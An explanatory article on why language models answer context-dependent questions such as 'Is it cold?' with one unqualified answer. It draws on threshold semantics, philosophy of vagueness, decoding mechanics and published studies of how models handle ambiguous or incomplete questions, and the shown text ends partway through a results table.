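# Why language models give one confident answer to questions that depend on context

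## What does a question such as "Is it cold?" leave unsaid?

A context-dependent question is one whose correct answer changes with unstated facts about the asker, the place, the time or the purpose. Examples include "Is it cold?", "Is that expensive?" and "Is he tall?" People in conversation rarely notice what is left unsaid, because they usually share a place, a season and some idea of why the question came up. Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, have much less of that shared background, yet they often give a single answer without stating what they assumed.

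Suppose it is 12 °C outdoors and someone types "Is it cold?" Nobody disputes the thermometer. The answer still depends on who is typing.

For a visitor from Singapore, 12 °C is cold, and a helpful answer would probably mention a coat. Daily temperatures in Singapore typically run between 25 and 34 °C, according to MS News' *5 most extreme weather days in S’pore*, and the country's record low, set in February 1989, is 19.0 °C, seven degrees warmer than 12 °C. When a Singapore weather station measured 20.1 °C in June 2026, a low for the year, The Star's *Temperature dips to 20.1°C in city-state* (2026) described this as a reprieve from the heat.

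At 12 °C, a resident of Tromsø, a Norwegian city north of the Arctic Circle, would answer with a plain no in January but be less definite in July. The normal January temperature there is −3.0 °C, and the warmest reading of January 2021 was 5.0 °C, according to *Tromsø (Vervarslinga) observation station*, a page on Yr, Norway's public weather service. That makes 12 °C startlingly warm for January. It is ordinary for July, when the average is 12.5 °C, according to the climate data website Climates to Travel.

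The third asker is a gardener deciding whether to plant out tomato seedlings. A common rule of thumb is to wait until the nights stay above roughly 10 °C, so a midday reading of 12 °C is little help. If the forecast for the night is 5 °C, the gardener needs to hear "yes, too cold", even if the afternoon is warm enough to go without a coat.

### A threshold that moves

Linguists and cognitive scientists have a compact way to describe what differs between these three people. On the threshold account,

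"x is cold" is true when T(x) < θ(c)

Here T(x) is the temperature of x, θ (theta) is the threshold beyond which the word applies, and c is the context. The word "cold" supplies the inequality, and the context sets the threshold. *Warm (for winter)* (Tessler, Lopez-Brau and Goodman, 2017) uses the same account for "warm", with the inequality reversed. Its example is a day of 16 °C, which many people would not call warm, though it could be warm for January. *Comparing the Threshold and Prototype Model for Gradable Adjectives* (Johnson, Sarafoglou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of 20 °C, which can count as warm for the weather in London and as cold for bathwater.

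An alternative to the threshold account is that people judge a temperature by whether it is closer to their idea of a typical cold day or a typical warm one. Johnson and colleagues tested both accounts against the judgements of 98 English speakers and found that they predicted almost the same answers, with a slight advantage for thresholds. Under either account, the answer depends on context, since a typical cold day also differs between Singapore and Tromsø.

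For the visitor from Singapore, θ might be around 20 °C. Since 12 is less than 20, "it is cold" comes out true. For the Tromsø resident in January, any sensible θ lies far below 12, and the same sentence comes out false. The gardener's θ is about 10 °C, and it comes from what the plants can tolerate; no survey of typical weather would supply it. (One could object that the gardener is really asking whether it is *too* cold, which is a slightly different sentence. But people do ask it in the shorter form.)

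The letter c covers several things, the first of which is the comparison class, the set of cases against which someone judges the present one. A day in January is also a day of the year, as Tessler and colleagues observe, so a speaker who says "it's warm" may mean warm for winter or warm for the year. Speakers often don't say which, but listeners usually work it out from what they know about the seasons and how people talk.

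The question also leaves out the population, meaning the people (or plants) whose tolerance sets the standard. In Hong Kong, a "cold weather day" is one on which the temperature falls to 12 °C or below. *HK to see up to 17 cold weather days this winter* (2025), a report by the city's public broadcaster, RTHK, included a photo caption urging the elderly to stay warm alongside the seasonal forecast. A healthy thirty-year-old has less reason to worry at the same temperature.

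Individuals within a population differ too. RTHK's *Temperatures fall as cold front hits city* (2025) quotes a man in Hong Kong who, on a 12 °C morning in February 2025, said that it was "very cold", much colder than he had expected, and also "still pleasant". During a cold spell the following winter, RTHK (2026) spoke to a resident who had started the day in a T-shirt and found the weather refreshing, but noticed that many other people were wearing several layers. These remarks to a reporter are not a survey, but they make it doubtful that specifying "for people in Hong Kong" would determine θ to the nearest degree.

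Purpose is what the asker means to do with the answer, such as get dressed, go for a run, plant tomatoes, or decide whether a bottle has been in the fridge long enough. It can override everything else in c. For example, knowing that 12 °C is normal in Tromsø in July doesn't help someone growing tomatoes there.

Place and time affect both the threshold, as the Tromsø case shows, and the temperature itself. On that same February morning in Hong Kong, the districts of Tai Po, Tuen Mun and Sha Tin were colder than the headline figure of 12 °C. The gardener has to think about tonight's temperature, whatever the thermometer reads at noon. So the question also leaves open which temperature to use as x, on the left of the inequality, and a reply can get that wrong even if its author has the right threshold in mind.

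These ingredients overlap, so a person rarely needs all five spelled out before answering. "January in Tromsø" gives a place, a time and a comparison class, and someone who knows that the asker is a gardener can guess at a purpose.

### What more information can settle

Missing context is only one reason a question may lack a single answer. Three others look similar, but the differences matter because asking for more detail resolves only some of these problems.

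An expression is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct readings. The answer to "When did President Bush take office?" is 1989 for the father and 2001 for the son. Single words can be ambiguous too. "Bat" can mean an animal or a piece of sports equipment.

An underspecified question has one clear meaning but omits information needed to fix one answer. No word in "How long is the flight to London?" has two senses, but the answer depends on where the flight starts, which the asker has not said. The setting normally fills such gaps. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011), a customer orders filet mignon without saying whether it should be cooked, and will be annoyed to get it raw in a restaurant but not at the butcher's.

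"Is it cold?" is underspecified in this way rather than ambiguous. "Cold" means the same thing in Singapore and Tromsø, but the threshold θ differs. The word "I" is similar. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, "I" keeps one meaning, though "I am hungry" is about a different person with each speaker.

A vague word has one meaning but no sharp boundary, so borderline cases remain even when all the facts are known. The standard example is "Is he bald?", because for some men even an exact count of their hairs would not settle the answer.

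Finally, the answer can depend on personal taste. Two people can eat from the same bowl, agree about everything in it, and still answer "Is coriander nice?" differently without either being mistaken.

Stengel-Eskin, Guallar-Blasco and Van Durme (2021), in *Human-Model Divergence in the Handling of Vagueness*, distinguish vagueness from ambiguity and underspecification, which are often "defeasible", meaning that more information can remove them. Once the person answering knows which Bush or which airport is meant, the difficulty disappears. More information doesn't remove vagueness, because someone who knows the exact number of grains in a pile of sand may still be unable to say whether it is a heap. Philosophers disagree about why, and some hold that a sharp boundary exists but that nobody can know where it is, though the person answering has the same difficulty whichever view is right.

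Questions of personal taste fall somewhere between the two. If someone asks whether coriander is nice, information about her can turn that into the answerable question of whether she would like it, and a friend who has cooked for her will know. That information cannot settle whether coriander is nice regardless of who eats it. The man in Hong Kong who found 12 °C very cold but still pleasant was judging both temperature and taste, and a person asking "Is it cold?" may want either judgement.

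Asking for more context does not always make a yes or no answer possible. Suppose the asker in the Tromsø example has supplied everything in c: she lives in Tromsø, it is July, she is going for a walk by the harbour, and she wants to know whether it is cold for the time of year. The average is 12.5 °C and the thermometer shows 12 °C. The answer is still that it is about normal, perhaps slightly cool, and asking her more questions would not change that.

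An institution can remove vagueness by defining its terms. The Hong Kong Observatory's *Descriptive terms* define "cold" as 8 to 12 °C, "cool" as 13 to 17 and "mild" as 18 to 22. The running example is cold on this scale, but would be cool if it were one degree warmer. Singapore's 20.1 °C, which made the news there for being so low, would be mild. A weather service needs fixed terms so that its forecasts mean the same thing every day. But the Observatory chose the 12 °C boundary rather than discovering it, and the scale doesn't help the gardener.

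Real questions often combine several of these features, and researchers do not use the labels uniformly. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe ambiguity as "the presence of multiple valid answers", which is broad enough to include the flight to London example. People also call almost any unclear statement ambiguous in ordinary speech. Anyone comparing two studies of how models handle "ambiguous questions" therefore needs to check what the questions lacked.

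### The possible replies

Someone who gets the question "Is it cold?" at 12 °C, whether a person or a program, can respond in at least six ways.

| Reply | Example | What becomes of the missing context |
|---|---|---|
| Flat yes | "Yes." | The answerer fills it in silently |
| Hedged yes | "Probably, yes." | The asker learns that there is doubt, but not about what |
| Temperature alone | "It's 12 °C." | The asker applies her own threshold |
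| Stated assumption | "Yes, if you're used to the tropics, as I'm assuming." | The answerer fills it in and tells the asker |
| Conditional answer | "Cold for someone from Singapore, warm for Tromsø in January, risky for tomatoes if the night is colder." | The asker picks the case that fits |
| Clarifying question | "What are you planning to do?" | The asker supplies it before getting an answer |

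The flat "yes" and the fourth reply both contain an assumption. A default assumption is the interpretation, place, population or purpose that a model adopts when the question gives none, and no one can get from 12 °C to "yes" without one. It becomes a stated assumption when the answer includes it. Either version would serve the visitor from Singapore equally well. The Tromsø resident could see at once that the stated version does not apply to her, whereas a bare "yes" would seem wrong to her.

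A hedge such as "probably" signals uncertainty, but here the weather is known and the answerer lacks only knowledge of the asker. The hedge gives the asker no clue that a fact about herself would change the answer. A word of degree can be more useful. "A little" would accurately describe the borderline July day in Tromsø, much as Stengel-Eskin and colleagues suggest that the best response to "is it cloudy?" may sometimes be "somewhat". Softened wording therefore suits vagueness but is a poor way to handle missing context, although the two kinds of reply look similar.

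Giving the temperature alone is safe, and for many people it is enough. It doesn't help anyone who cannot interpret the number, such as an American who thinks in Fahrenheit or a first-time gardener who doesn't know what temperatures a tomato plant can stand. Asking a clarifying question is a form of abstention, which means declining to give an answer, and it requires the asker to send another message. The best reply depends on how serious a mistake would be and how much trouble the extra exchange would cause. People often combine replies, as in "12 degrees, so take a jacket if you feel the cold".

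### How a chat model arrives at a reply

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it uses all the text so far to compute how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "It is 12 °C outdoors. Is it cold?" the probabilities might be 0.6 for "Yes", 0.2 for "It" and 0.05 for "That", with the rest spread over thousands of other tokens (these numbers are invented). The program then picks either the most probable token or one at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. Many recent models first generate working notes in the same way, then write the visible answer.

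The 0.6 in this example is the probability that the reply begins with "Yes", not the probability that the day is cold. A model could assign a high probability to "Yes" merely because people in its training texts tend to answer that way, whatever threshold for "cold" they had in mind.

Developers train a chat model in stages. In the first, pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers so that it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a document, but it may follow a question with more questions, since some documents look like that. Next, in instruction tuning, developers train the model further on example requests paired with suitable responses, which makes it much more likely to reply to a request. In preference training, human or automated raters compare or score replies, and developers train the model towards the ones the raters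 prefer.

The only context a model has for a reply is what it learned in training and the text in its input. That text may include earlier messages, or a date and location that the application has inserted, and either can narrow down c considerably. When the input contains only a temperature and the words "Is it cold?", the model generates its answer in the same way, and no step requires a value for θ(c) before the first token appears.

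## How do people and models decide where "cold" begins?

Someone who hears "it's warm outside" in January has to infer both the comparison class and the threshold for "warm". Cognitive scientists have a mathematical model of how listeners might infer both at once.

### Inferring the threshold and the comparison class together

In 2017, Tessler and colleagues described understanding as reasoning about why a speaker chose certain words. They start with an imaginary literal listener, who already knows the comparison class and the threshold. On hearing "it's warm", this listener rules out every temperature at or below the threshold and weights the rest by how often they occur in the class. They then add an imaginary speaker, who knows the temperature and tends to choose the words that best lead the literal listener to it.

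The real listener knows neither the class nor the threshold, and often not the exact temperature. She reasons backwards from what the speaker said, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on new evidence:

P(x, c, θ | "warm") ∝ S("warm" | x, c, θ) × P(x | January) × P(c) × P(θ)

Here c stands for the comparison class alone, and ∝ means "is proportional to". The left side is the probability of a temperature x, a class c and a threshold θ, given that the speaker said "warm". On the right, S is the probability that the speaker would say "warm" if those were the true values. The remaining terms are the listener's prior beliefs about which temperatures are plausible in January, which comparison classes people tend to use, and where the threshold might lie. Because all three unknowns are in one formula, evidence about any of them shifts beliefs about the others.

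A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that January days in some town average 5 °C with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread around the average) of 4 °C. Over the whole year, days average 15 °C with a standard deviation of 8 °C. The thermometer reads 12 °C. Measured in standard deviations from the average, that is

January: (12 − 5) / 4 = 1.75

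Whole year: (12 − 15) / 8 = −0.375

If the temperatures follow a bell curve, the day is warmer than about 96% of January days but only about 35% of the days in the year.

Now let the threshold for "warm" be unknown, with every value within three standard deviations of the class average equally likely. For January the possible thresholds run from −7 to 17 °C, and 12 °C exceeds 79% of them. For the year they run from −9 to 39 °C, and 12 °C exceeds 44%. Imagine a listener who can see the thermometer and starts out thinking the two classes equally likely. When she hears "it's warm", she gets

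P(January | "warm") = 0.79 / (0.79 + 0.44) ≈ 0.64

She can also rule out every threshold above 12 °C, so she has learned something about both the class and the threshold from a single remark. If the speaker had said "it's cold", the shares would have been 21% for January and 56% for the year, and the probability that the speaker meant the whole year would have been about 0.73.

This version assumes the speaker only avoids saying false things. In the full account, the speaker also tries to be informative, which favours narrow classes. January temperatures vary less than temperatures over the year, so "warm for January" narrows down the temperature more than "warm for the year".

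### What people did in the experiments

Tessler and colleagues tested these predictions on 264 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. In one item, Tanya lives in Maryland, steps outside in winter and tells a friend, "It's warm." Participants chose whether she meant warm compared with other winter days or with other days of the year. Other items concerned height, price, duration and weight.

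As predicted, the positive word ("warm") led more people to the narrow comparison than the negative word ("cold") did for categories low on a scale, such as winter days. The effect reversed for categories high on a scale, such as summer days. People also preferred the narrow comparison overall.

Another 100 people answered questions such as whether a winter day would be warm relative to other days of the year. Their answers let the researchers estimate common beliefs about temperatures, heights and prices without asking anyone for numbers. With those estimates, the account explained 96.5% of the variation between items in the first experiment. However, the researchers estimated the beliefs from both sets of answers together, so this figure shows how closely the account can fit these data, and it may not predict new data as well.

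In a larger study from 2022, Tessler and colleagues let people name the comparison class themselves. The 750 participants who passed the checks completed sentences such as "They're tall relative to other ___." The 540 items covered 15 pairs of adjectives. About 60% of the usable answers repeated the specific category in the item, such as basketball players, and the rest were mostly broader, such as people. Someone who calls a basketball player tall probably means tall for a person, while someone who calls a jockey tall probably means tall for a jockey.

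The study also tested whether listeners need to think about the speaker. A simpler listener could take the sentence literally and judge which is more probable, a basketball player who is tall for a basketball player or a person who is tall for a person. This listener cannot know that the man is a basketball player and also suppose that the speaker is comparing him with everybody. The simpler account predicts the opposite pattern, which the participants did not show.

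Knowledge of heights and temperatures explained only about 14% of the variation between items when the researchers' account treated all comparison classes as equally likely at the outset. Adding a preference for "basic-level" categories, the middle level of generality at which people usually name things ("dog" rather than "animal" or "Great Dane"), raised the figure to roughly 71%. Adding how often people use each category name raised it to 77%. So listeners rely heavily on which comparisons come readily to mind, which the formula represents as P(c).

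That matters for the question "Is it cold?" because the person asking has not described the temperature. In the experiments, the listener's main clue was that a speaker who knew the temperature had chosen "warm" over "cold". Someone answering the question has no such clue and must rely on P(c) and whatever they know about the setting, which for a language model is often very little.

### Does a borderline question have a correct answer?

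Even when everyone agrees that "cold" means cold for January in this town, some temperatures remain borderline. Philosophers illustrate this problem with the sorites paradox. A January day at −10 °C is certainly cold, and warming a cold day by 0.1 °C never seems to stop it being cold. Yet 450 such steps lead to 35 °C, which by this reasoning should also be cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* lists conditions for such an argument, including an ordered series of values on a dimension that determines whether the word applies. For "cold", temperatures form that series.

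Philosophers disagree about which step of the sorites argument goes wrong, and therefore about whether a borderline yes-or-no question has a correct answer. Contextualists hold that the correct answer depends on the context. In *Notes to Sorites Paradox*, Hyde and Raffman (2018) count the comparison class as part of the context and allow that purposes, the speaker's interests and standards of application can be too. On this theory, two people can answer "yes" and "no" about the same 12 °C day and both be right. A flat "yes" is correct if it fits the standard in force, but the asker may have had a different standard in mind.

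One objection to contextualism is that borderline cases seem to remain even when the context is fixed. Contextualists can reply that the standard shifts even while someone is deciding. Raffman and Hyde (2025), in a newer edition of the same notes, give the example that speakers classify an age of exactly 65 as old when they consider it alongside 65 years and a day, but as middle-aged when they consider it alongside 65 years less a day. If "cold" works the same way, people can't find its boundary because the boundary moves when they consider temperatures near it.

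Epistemic theorists, among them Timothy Williamson and Roy Sorensen, hold that the boundary is sharp but that nobody can know where it lies. On this view, "Is it cold?" has a correct answer even in borderline cases, but a flat "yes" in such a case is a guess that nobody could check. It is hard to explain what could have put the boundary at, for example, 11.83 °C rather than 11.84 °C, when people use the word far less precisely than that. Defenders answer that not knowing how usage fixes a boundary does not prove that there is none.

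Supervaluationists, whose theory Kit Fine developed in the 1970s, say that a borderline question has no correct yes-or-no answer. There are many acceptable places to draw the line, and a sentence is true only if it is true for all of them. Suppose the acceptable thresholds for "cold" run from 10 to 14 °C. A day at 5 °C is cold under every threshold, and a day at 20 °C is cold under none. A day at 12 °C is cold if the threshold is 13 and not cold if it is 11, so "it is cold" is neither true nor false. "Either it is cold or it isn't" is still true, because it is true for every threshold. The theory also has the awkward consequence that "there is an exact temperature at which cold ends" is true, even though no particular temperature is the one.

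Another option is to treat truth as a matter of degree, so that "it is cold" might be half true at 12 °C. Engineers have used this idea, called fuzzy logic, since the 1960s. It works better for answers such as "somewhat" than for "yes" or "no".

Experiments on how people use these words do not settle the dispute, because averaging sharp thresholds from different people can produce a smooth curve. Johnson and colleagues asked each participant at what temperature a London summer's day becomes cold or warm. For every temperature on the scale, they drew one of the reported thresholds at random, scored the day 0 if it fell below the threshold and 1 otherwise, and repeated this 10,000 times. The average scores rose gradually from cold to warm and came close to the participants' graded judgements.

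The theories are relevant to how developers train models. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues point out that a data set that labels every picture either cloudy or not cloudy treats the boundary as known, which conflicts with the epistemic theory. Contextualism is easier to reconcile with such labels if the input includes the context they depend on, but a question like "Is it cold?" rarely includes that context on its own.

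### How models have handled vague words

Most experiments on how models handle vague words predate today's chat assistants, so they are more useful as history than as evidence about current products.

In 2021, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues studied LXMERT, a 2019 model that answered questions about pictures by choosing from a fixed list of answers. They selected questions containing "sunny", "cloudy", "new", "old", "adult" or "young", and had people answer by moving a slider between "no" and "yes". For "Is it cloudy?", the average slider positions formed a smooth S-shaped curve, and people largely agreed even about the pictures in the middle. LXMERT's outputs for the same pictures were near 0 or 1. It assigned more than 98% of its probability to "yes" and "no" combined, though its list of answers also included "partly cloudy" and "overcast".

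LXMERT was also less accurate on the borderline pictures. For "sunny", in one of the two data sets, it was right 99.67% of the time when all ten human labels agreed and 69.78% of the time when at least one differed. Some drop was inevitable, because no answer can match ten people who disagree. The model's extreme outputs are harder to justify, but its training data may explain them, because the single-word labels didn't show that some cases were less clear than others. Text-only models of the period behaved similarly when the researchers had them judge whether dictionary-style definitions were true.

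In *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing*, Misra and Rayz (2021) tested how RoBERTa, another model from 2019, relates temperatures to the words "freezing", "cold", "cool", "warm" and "hot". The model had extra training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Given "It is 70 degrees in the living room", for example, it produced a score for whether "It is warm in the living room" follows. The researchers used it to score 13,410 such pairs.

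The scores changed broadly sensibly with temperature. At 70 degrees with no unit stated, "cool" scored 0.928, "warm" 0.902, "hot" 0.713 and "cold" 0.002. The curve for "hot" resembled the curve for "warm" squared, which is how fuzzy logic traditionally represents "very warm". This looks more graded than LXMERT's behaviour, but the researchers smoothed noisy scores to draw their curves, so the model's individual judgements were less orderly than the curves. The model also made plain errors, such as leaning more towards "cold" than "hot" at 50 °C, which is hotter than almost any inhabited place ever gets.

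When the sentence gave no unit, the scores followed the Fahrenheit pattern much more closely than the Celsius one. Misra and Rayz suggest that the cause was training text with a strong American influence. Whatever the cause, the model assumed a unit by default, and its output didn't show this. A person who thinks in Celsius and reads "It is warm" about a room at 70 degrees would have no hint that the model had assumed Fahrenheit.

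Lipkin, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating statistical language models as pragmatic reasoners*, came closest to measuring a model's θ directly. They gave code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model for writing code, a description of a tug-of-war game in which players' strength averages 50 with a standard deviation of 20. They measured the probability the model assigned to each translation of "Jack is strong" into code, from "strength above 0" to "strength above 100" in steps of ten. Sixty people, split between two experiments, marked their own thresholds on a slider.

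For "strong", the model spread its probabilities over several thresholds, mostly above the average of 50, and "very strong" moved them higher. These probabilities resembled the spread of human answers. The model also adjusted to comparison classes. In the second experiment, where beginners averaged 30, intermediate players 50 and professionals 70, the model matched people on 17 of 18 sentences. These included most of the sentences that only hinted at the class, with phrases such as "someone new to the game".

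The model did much worse with "weak", setting the threshold too high, and it also did poorly with "not strong". "Cold", like "weak", is the negative word of its pair, so the success with "strong" may not extend to it. The researchers also used human answers to the other sentences to tune how concentrated the model's probabilities were. The match with human answers therefore reflects where the model places the threshold more than how confident it is.

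*VAQUUM* (2025) compared people's judgements of a related kind of word, such as "few" and "many", with those of models that take both pictures and text. The models followed human patterns to some extent, and instruction-tuned models generally did better, but the agreement depended on how the researchers asked the question.

Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested how a model turns vague words into numbers. He told Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, that architects should spend "slightly", "considerably" or "drastically" more time on innovation, and had it set the percentage. He tested ten such words, 30 times each, and got five different typical values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" produced 50% in every run. "Moderately" typically produced 45%, lower than "slightly", and the two strongest words produced 70%.

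Stating the current percentage changed the results a lot. At a starting point of 0 or 5%, strong words led to much higher settings than weak ones. At 75%, all ten words typically led to the same setting, 80%. At 89%, the model made small increases for the weaker words but usually declined to act on "considerably", "substantially", "significantly" and "dramatically", while "drastically" normally led to a setting close to the maximum. Some of this is reasonable, since "considerably more" means little when there is almost nothing left to add, but it is harder to justify acting on "drastically" and not on "dramatically".

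The experiment tested one model on one artificial task. It had no human baseline, so people might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same instruction. Tabach also did not test a request without such a word, so 50% may be the model's usual response to "more".

Very few published studies, if any, seem to have directly tested how the chat models of 2025 and 2026 interpret "cold", "tall" or "expensive". It is therefore unclear whether these models share LXMERT's extreme outputs or RoBERTa's confusion at 50 °C, or whether they have human-like thresholds for everyday adjectives.

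### From a graded probability to one word

Even if a current model had a perfectly graded sense of "cold", a user could still get a flat answer, because the program has to turn probabilities into words. For example, an application might accept only "yes" or "no", and the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.6 at 12 °C. If the program always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), the reply is "yes" every time. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect at other temperatures.

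| Temperature | Probability of "yes" | Reply under greedy decoding | "Yes" replies in 100 random draws, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 °C | 0.95 | Yes | 95 |
| 10 °C | 0.80 | Yes | 80 |
| 12 °C | 0.60 | Yes | 60 |
| 14 °C | 0.30 | No | 30 |
| 16 °C | 0.10 | No | 10 |

The probabilities fall gradually, but the greedy reply changes abruptly where they cross 0.5, between 12 and 14 °C. In effect, the system has a sharp threshold that nobody chose. Its "yes" at 12 °C is also identical to its "yes" at 8 °C.

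Drawing tokens at random avoids the abrupt change but doesn't help the individual user, who normally sees one draw. Sixty people in a hundred would read "yes" and forty would read "no", with no sign in either case that the decision was close. Most systems also let developers adjust how random the draw is, through a setting that happens to be called temperature and has nothing to do with the weather. For a setting T above zero, the adjusted probability of "yes" is

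p(yes)^(1/T) / [p(yes)^(1/T) + p(no)^(1/T)]

If p(yes) is 0.6, temperature scaling leaves it unchanged when T is 1, and raises it to about 0.64 when T is 0.7 and 0.88 when T is 0.2. As T approaches 0, the probability approaches 1, which is greedy decoding. Tabach ran his experiment with T at 0 and at 0.7. The numbers varied more at 0.7, but the distinctions between the words did not return. Random sampling varies the replies but cannot add a distinction that is missing from the underlying probabilities.

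How a question is asked also affects how well a model does. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compared several ways of testing whether models grasp the role of emphasis in a sentence. Asking them to choose between two sentences worked better than asking for a "yes" or "no" about one. For the larger models in Google's Gemma 4 family, it also worked better than comparing the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences. The study did not test vague adjectives such as "cold", but it suggests that a model's yes-or-no answers may not show everything it has learned.

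A chat model can reply "a bit chilly" or "that depends on what you're used to" instead of "Yes" or "No", if its training has made such openings probable enough to compete.

Even a developer who could see the 0.6 would not know what lay behind it. Perhaps the case is borderline, and the model would give 0.6 for any asker. Or perhaps the model has averaged over very different askers:

p(yes) = 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.60

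In this invented mixture, the model assigns a 60% probability that the asker lives somewhere hot, where "yes" is almost certain, and a 40% probability that she lives somewhere like Tromsø, where "no" is almost certain. One sentence about where she lives would move the probability of "yes" to 96% or 6%, whereas more information would not help in the borderline case. Without that sentence, greedy decoding produces "yes" for both askers, even though the model would assign "no" a 94% probability if the prompt said the asker lived in Tromsø.

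## Do models notice that a question is incomplete, and what do they do about it?

A question about December that omits the year is a simple test of whether a model notices missing information. People usually take such a question to mean the most recent December. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how several chat models from 2024 and 2025 answered such questions, mostly when told to use a single word.

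OpenAI's GPT-4.1 answered "Yes" to the title question, although Obama left office in January 2017. It also answered "Yes" when asked whether any mammoths were still alive in December, and gave "Enslaved" as the social status of the Black population of Alabama in June. It usually assigned these answers a probability close to 100%. Changing the month or replacing Obama with George Washington made no difference.

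The date did affect GPT-4.1's answer to a question about Germany. Asked whether the people ruling Germany on 7 December were Nazis, the model gave "yes" a probability of 100%, but for 12 December it gave only 20%. The best-known event on 7 December is the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, so the model probably inferred that year from the date.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro noted in its working notes that the mammoth question was ambiguous, but settled on whether mammoths existed during the time of year now called December. When the user challenged this, the model suggested that the question might be about the last December before mammoths died out. It never considered the most recent December, which was the obvious reading.

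GPT-4.1 did somewhat better on the Alabama question when it could answer in a whole sentence. It typically placed its answer in the era of segregation, so the reader can at least see which period it assumed. But an answer that begins "In June, during the era of segregation" still doesn't suit someone asking about last June.

The post's author suggests that training rewards guessing, and that models learn from text without dates, where "in June" could refer to any year. The author concedes that undated text doesn't explain why the older GPT-4o more often gave the answer a person would give. More speculatively, training on mathematics and code may encourage models to check whether the statement was true in any past December. Mammoths may also be a special case, because the discovery that some survived on an Arctic island until about 4,000 years ago got a lot of news coverage.

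Readers of the post raised reasonable objections. A one-word limit leaves little room to ask which year the user means, and questions like these resemble history exam questions taken out of context. One reader had assumed the December in the title was December 2016. Another could not reproduce the results in the Claude app, which inserts the current date into the model's input. The author had used Claude without the date and got some of the same strange answers.

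These informal tests did not measure how often the problem occurs, but they show that models can respond to the same gap in different ways. GPT-5, on its lowest reasoning setting, gave the human reading even less often than GPT-4.1 but was much more likely to reply "Unclear" or "Year?".

### Judging a question and answering it

Larger studies often use AmbigQA, a dataset published in 2020. Min and colleagues built it by taking questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, and recording the plausible answers to each. More than half of the questions had several. The answer to "Who played Annie?", for example, depends on whether the asker means the 1982, 1999 or 2014 film. Other questions omit a year or a country, so the dataset's label "ambiguous" also covers underspecified questions. Another dataset, CLAMBER, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether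 models can identify ambiguous requests and clarify them.

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, drew 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. They had ten models answer each one directly. Separately, they gave the models a definition of ambiguity and had them judge whether each question was ambiguous. Another model, GPT-5 nano, checked the direct answers for refusals and clarifying questions.

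The table gives the results when the models had no reference passages to consult.

| Model | Ambiguous questions judged ambiguous | Clear questions judged ambiguous | Ambiguous questions that led to a clarifying question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.7% |
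| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% |

When asked whether questions were ambiguous, eight of the ten models recognised roughly 60 to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When answering those questions normally, none asked for clarification more than 4.9% of the time. Su and Cardie conclude that models often detect ambiguity but don't show it in their answers.

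The results for clear questions suggest that "know" is too strong a word for several of these models. Qwen2.5-14B called about 70% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous, but also 68% of the clear ones, so it could barely tell them apart. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a difference of about 24 percentage points. Some of the false alarms may be defensible, since a reader who looks hard enough can find a second meaning in almost any question. Even so, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model that asked for clarification most often, did so slightly more for clear questions (5.4%) than for ambiguous ones.

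However accurate the judgements were, they didn't match behaviour. GPT-4.1 labelled three-quarters of the ambiguous questions as ambiguous when asked to classify them, but asked for clarification on about one in 300 when answering them.

Su and Cardie also repeated the tests with relevant Wikipedia passages in the input. The passages made answers more accurate, but GPT-4o's recognition of ambiguous questions fell from 80.3% to 62.4%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate of clarifying questions fell from 2.3% to 0.3%. They suggest that the models treated the passages as a sign that the question was answerable. A passage about the 1982 film supplies an answer to "Who played Annie?", but it can't show which film the asker meant.

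The models also attributed ambiguity to shared names more often than people did, and to unclear scope less often. For example, the scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the asker might want continents, countries or individual battles. The useful answer depends on her purpose, much as it does with "Is it cold?".

All ten models are old by late-2026 standards. Their exact versions are slightly uncertain because one appendix table lists Claude 4.5 models where the main text lists Claude 3.5. The automated labels are also noisy. For ambiguous questions, GPT-5 nano labeled 99.5% of GPT-4.1's replies as containing an answer, 0.3% as containing a clarifying question and none as containing a refusal, but only 91.7% as containing an answer and nothing else. These figures cannot all be right, so small differences between models in the last column of the table mean very little.

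A reply that stated its assumption, such as "In the 1982 film, Aileen Quinn played Annie", counted as a plain answer. The results therefore show that models rarely asked for clarification, but not how often they guessed without telling the reader.

### When the subject of the question is missing

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) checked whether models state their assumptions. They took 142 factual questions from existing tests and made an incomplete copy of each by removing the person or thing it was about. A question about which tribe Geronimo led became "Of which tribe was this chief?" In May 2026, they put both versions to five open-weight models, which anyone can download: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next and Nemotron 3 Super.

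| Outcome | Complete question | Incomplete question |
|---|---|---|
| Expected answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Clarifying question or refusal, with no answer | 1.7% | 33.7% |

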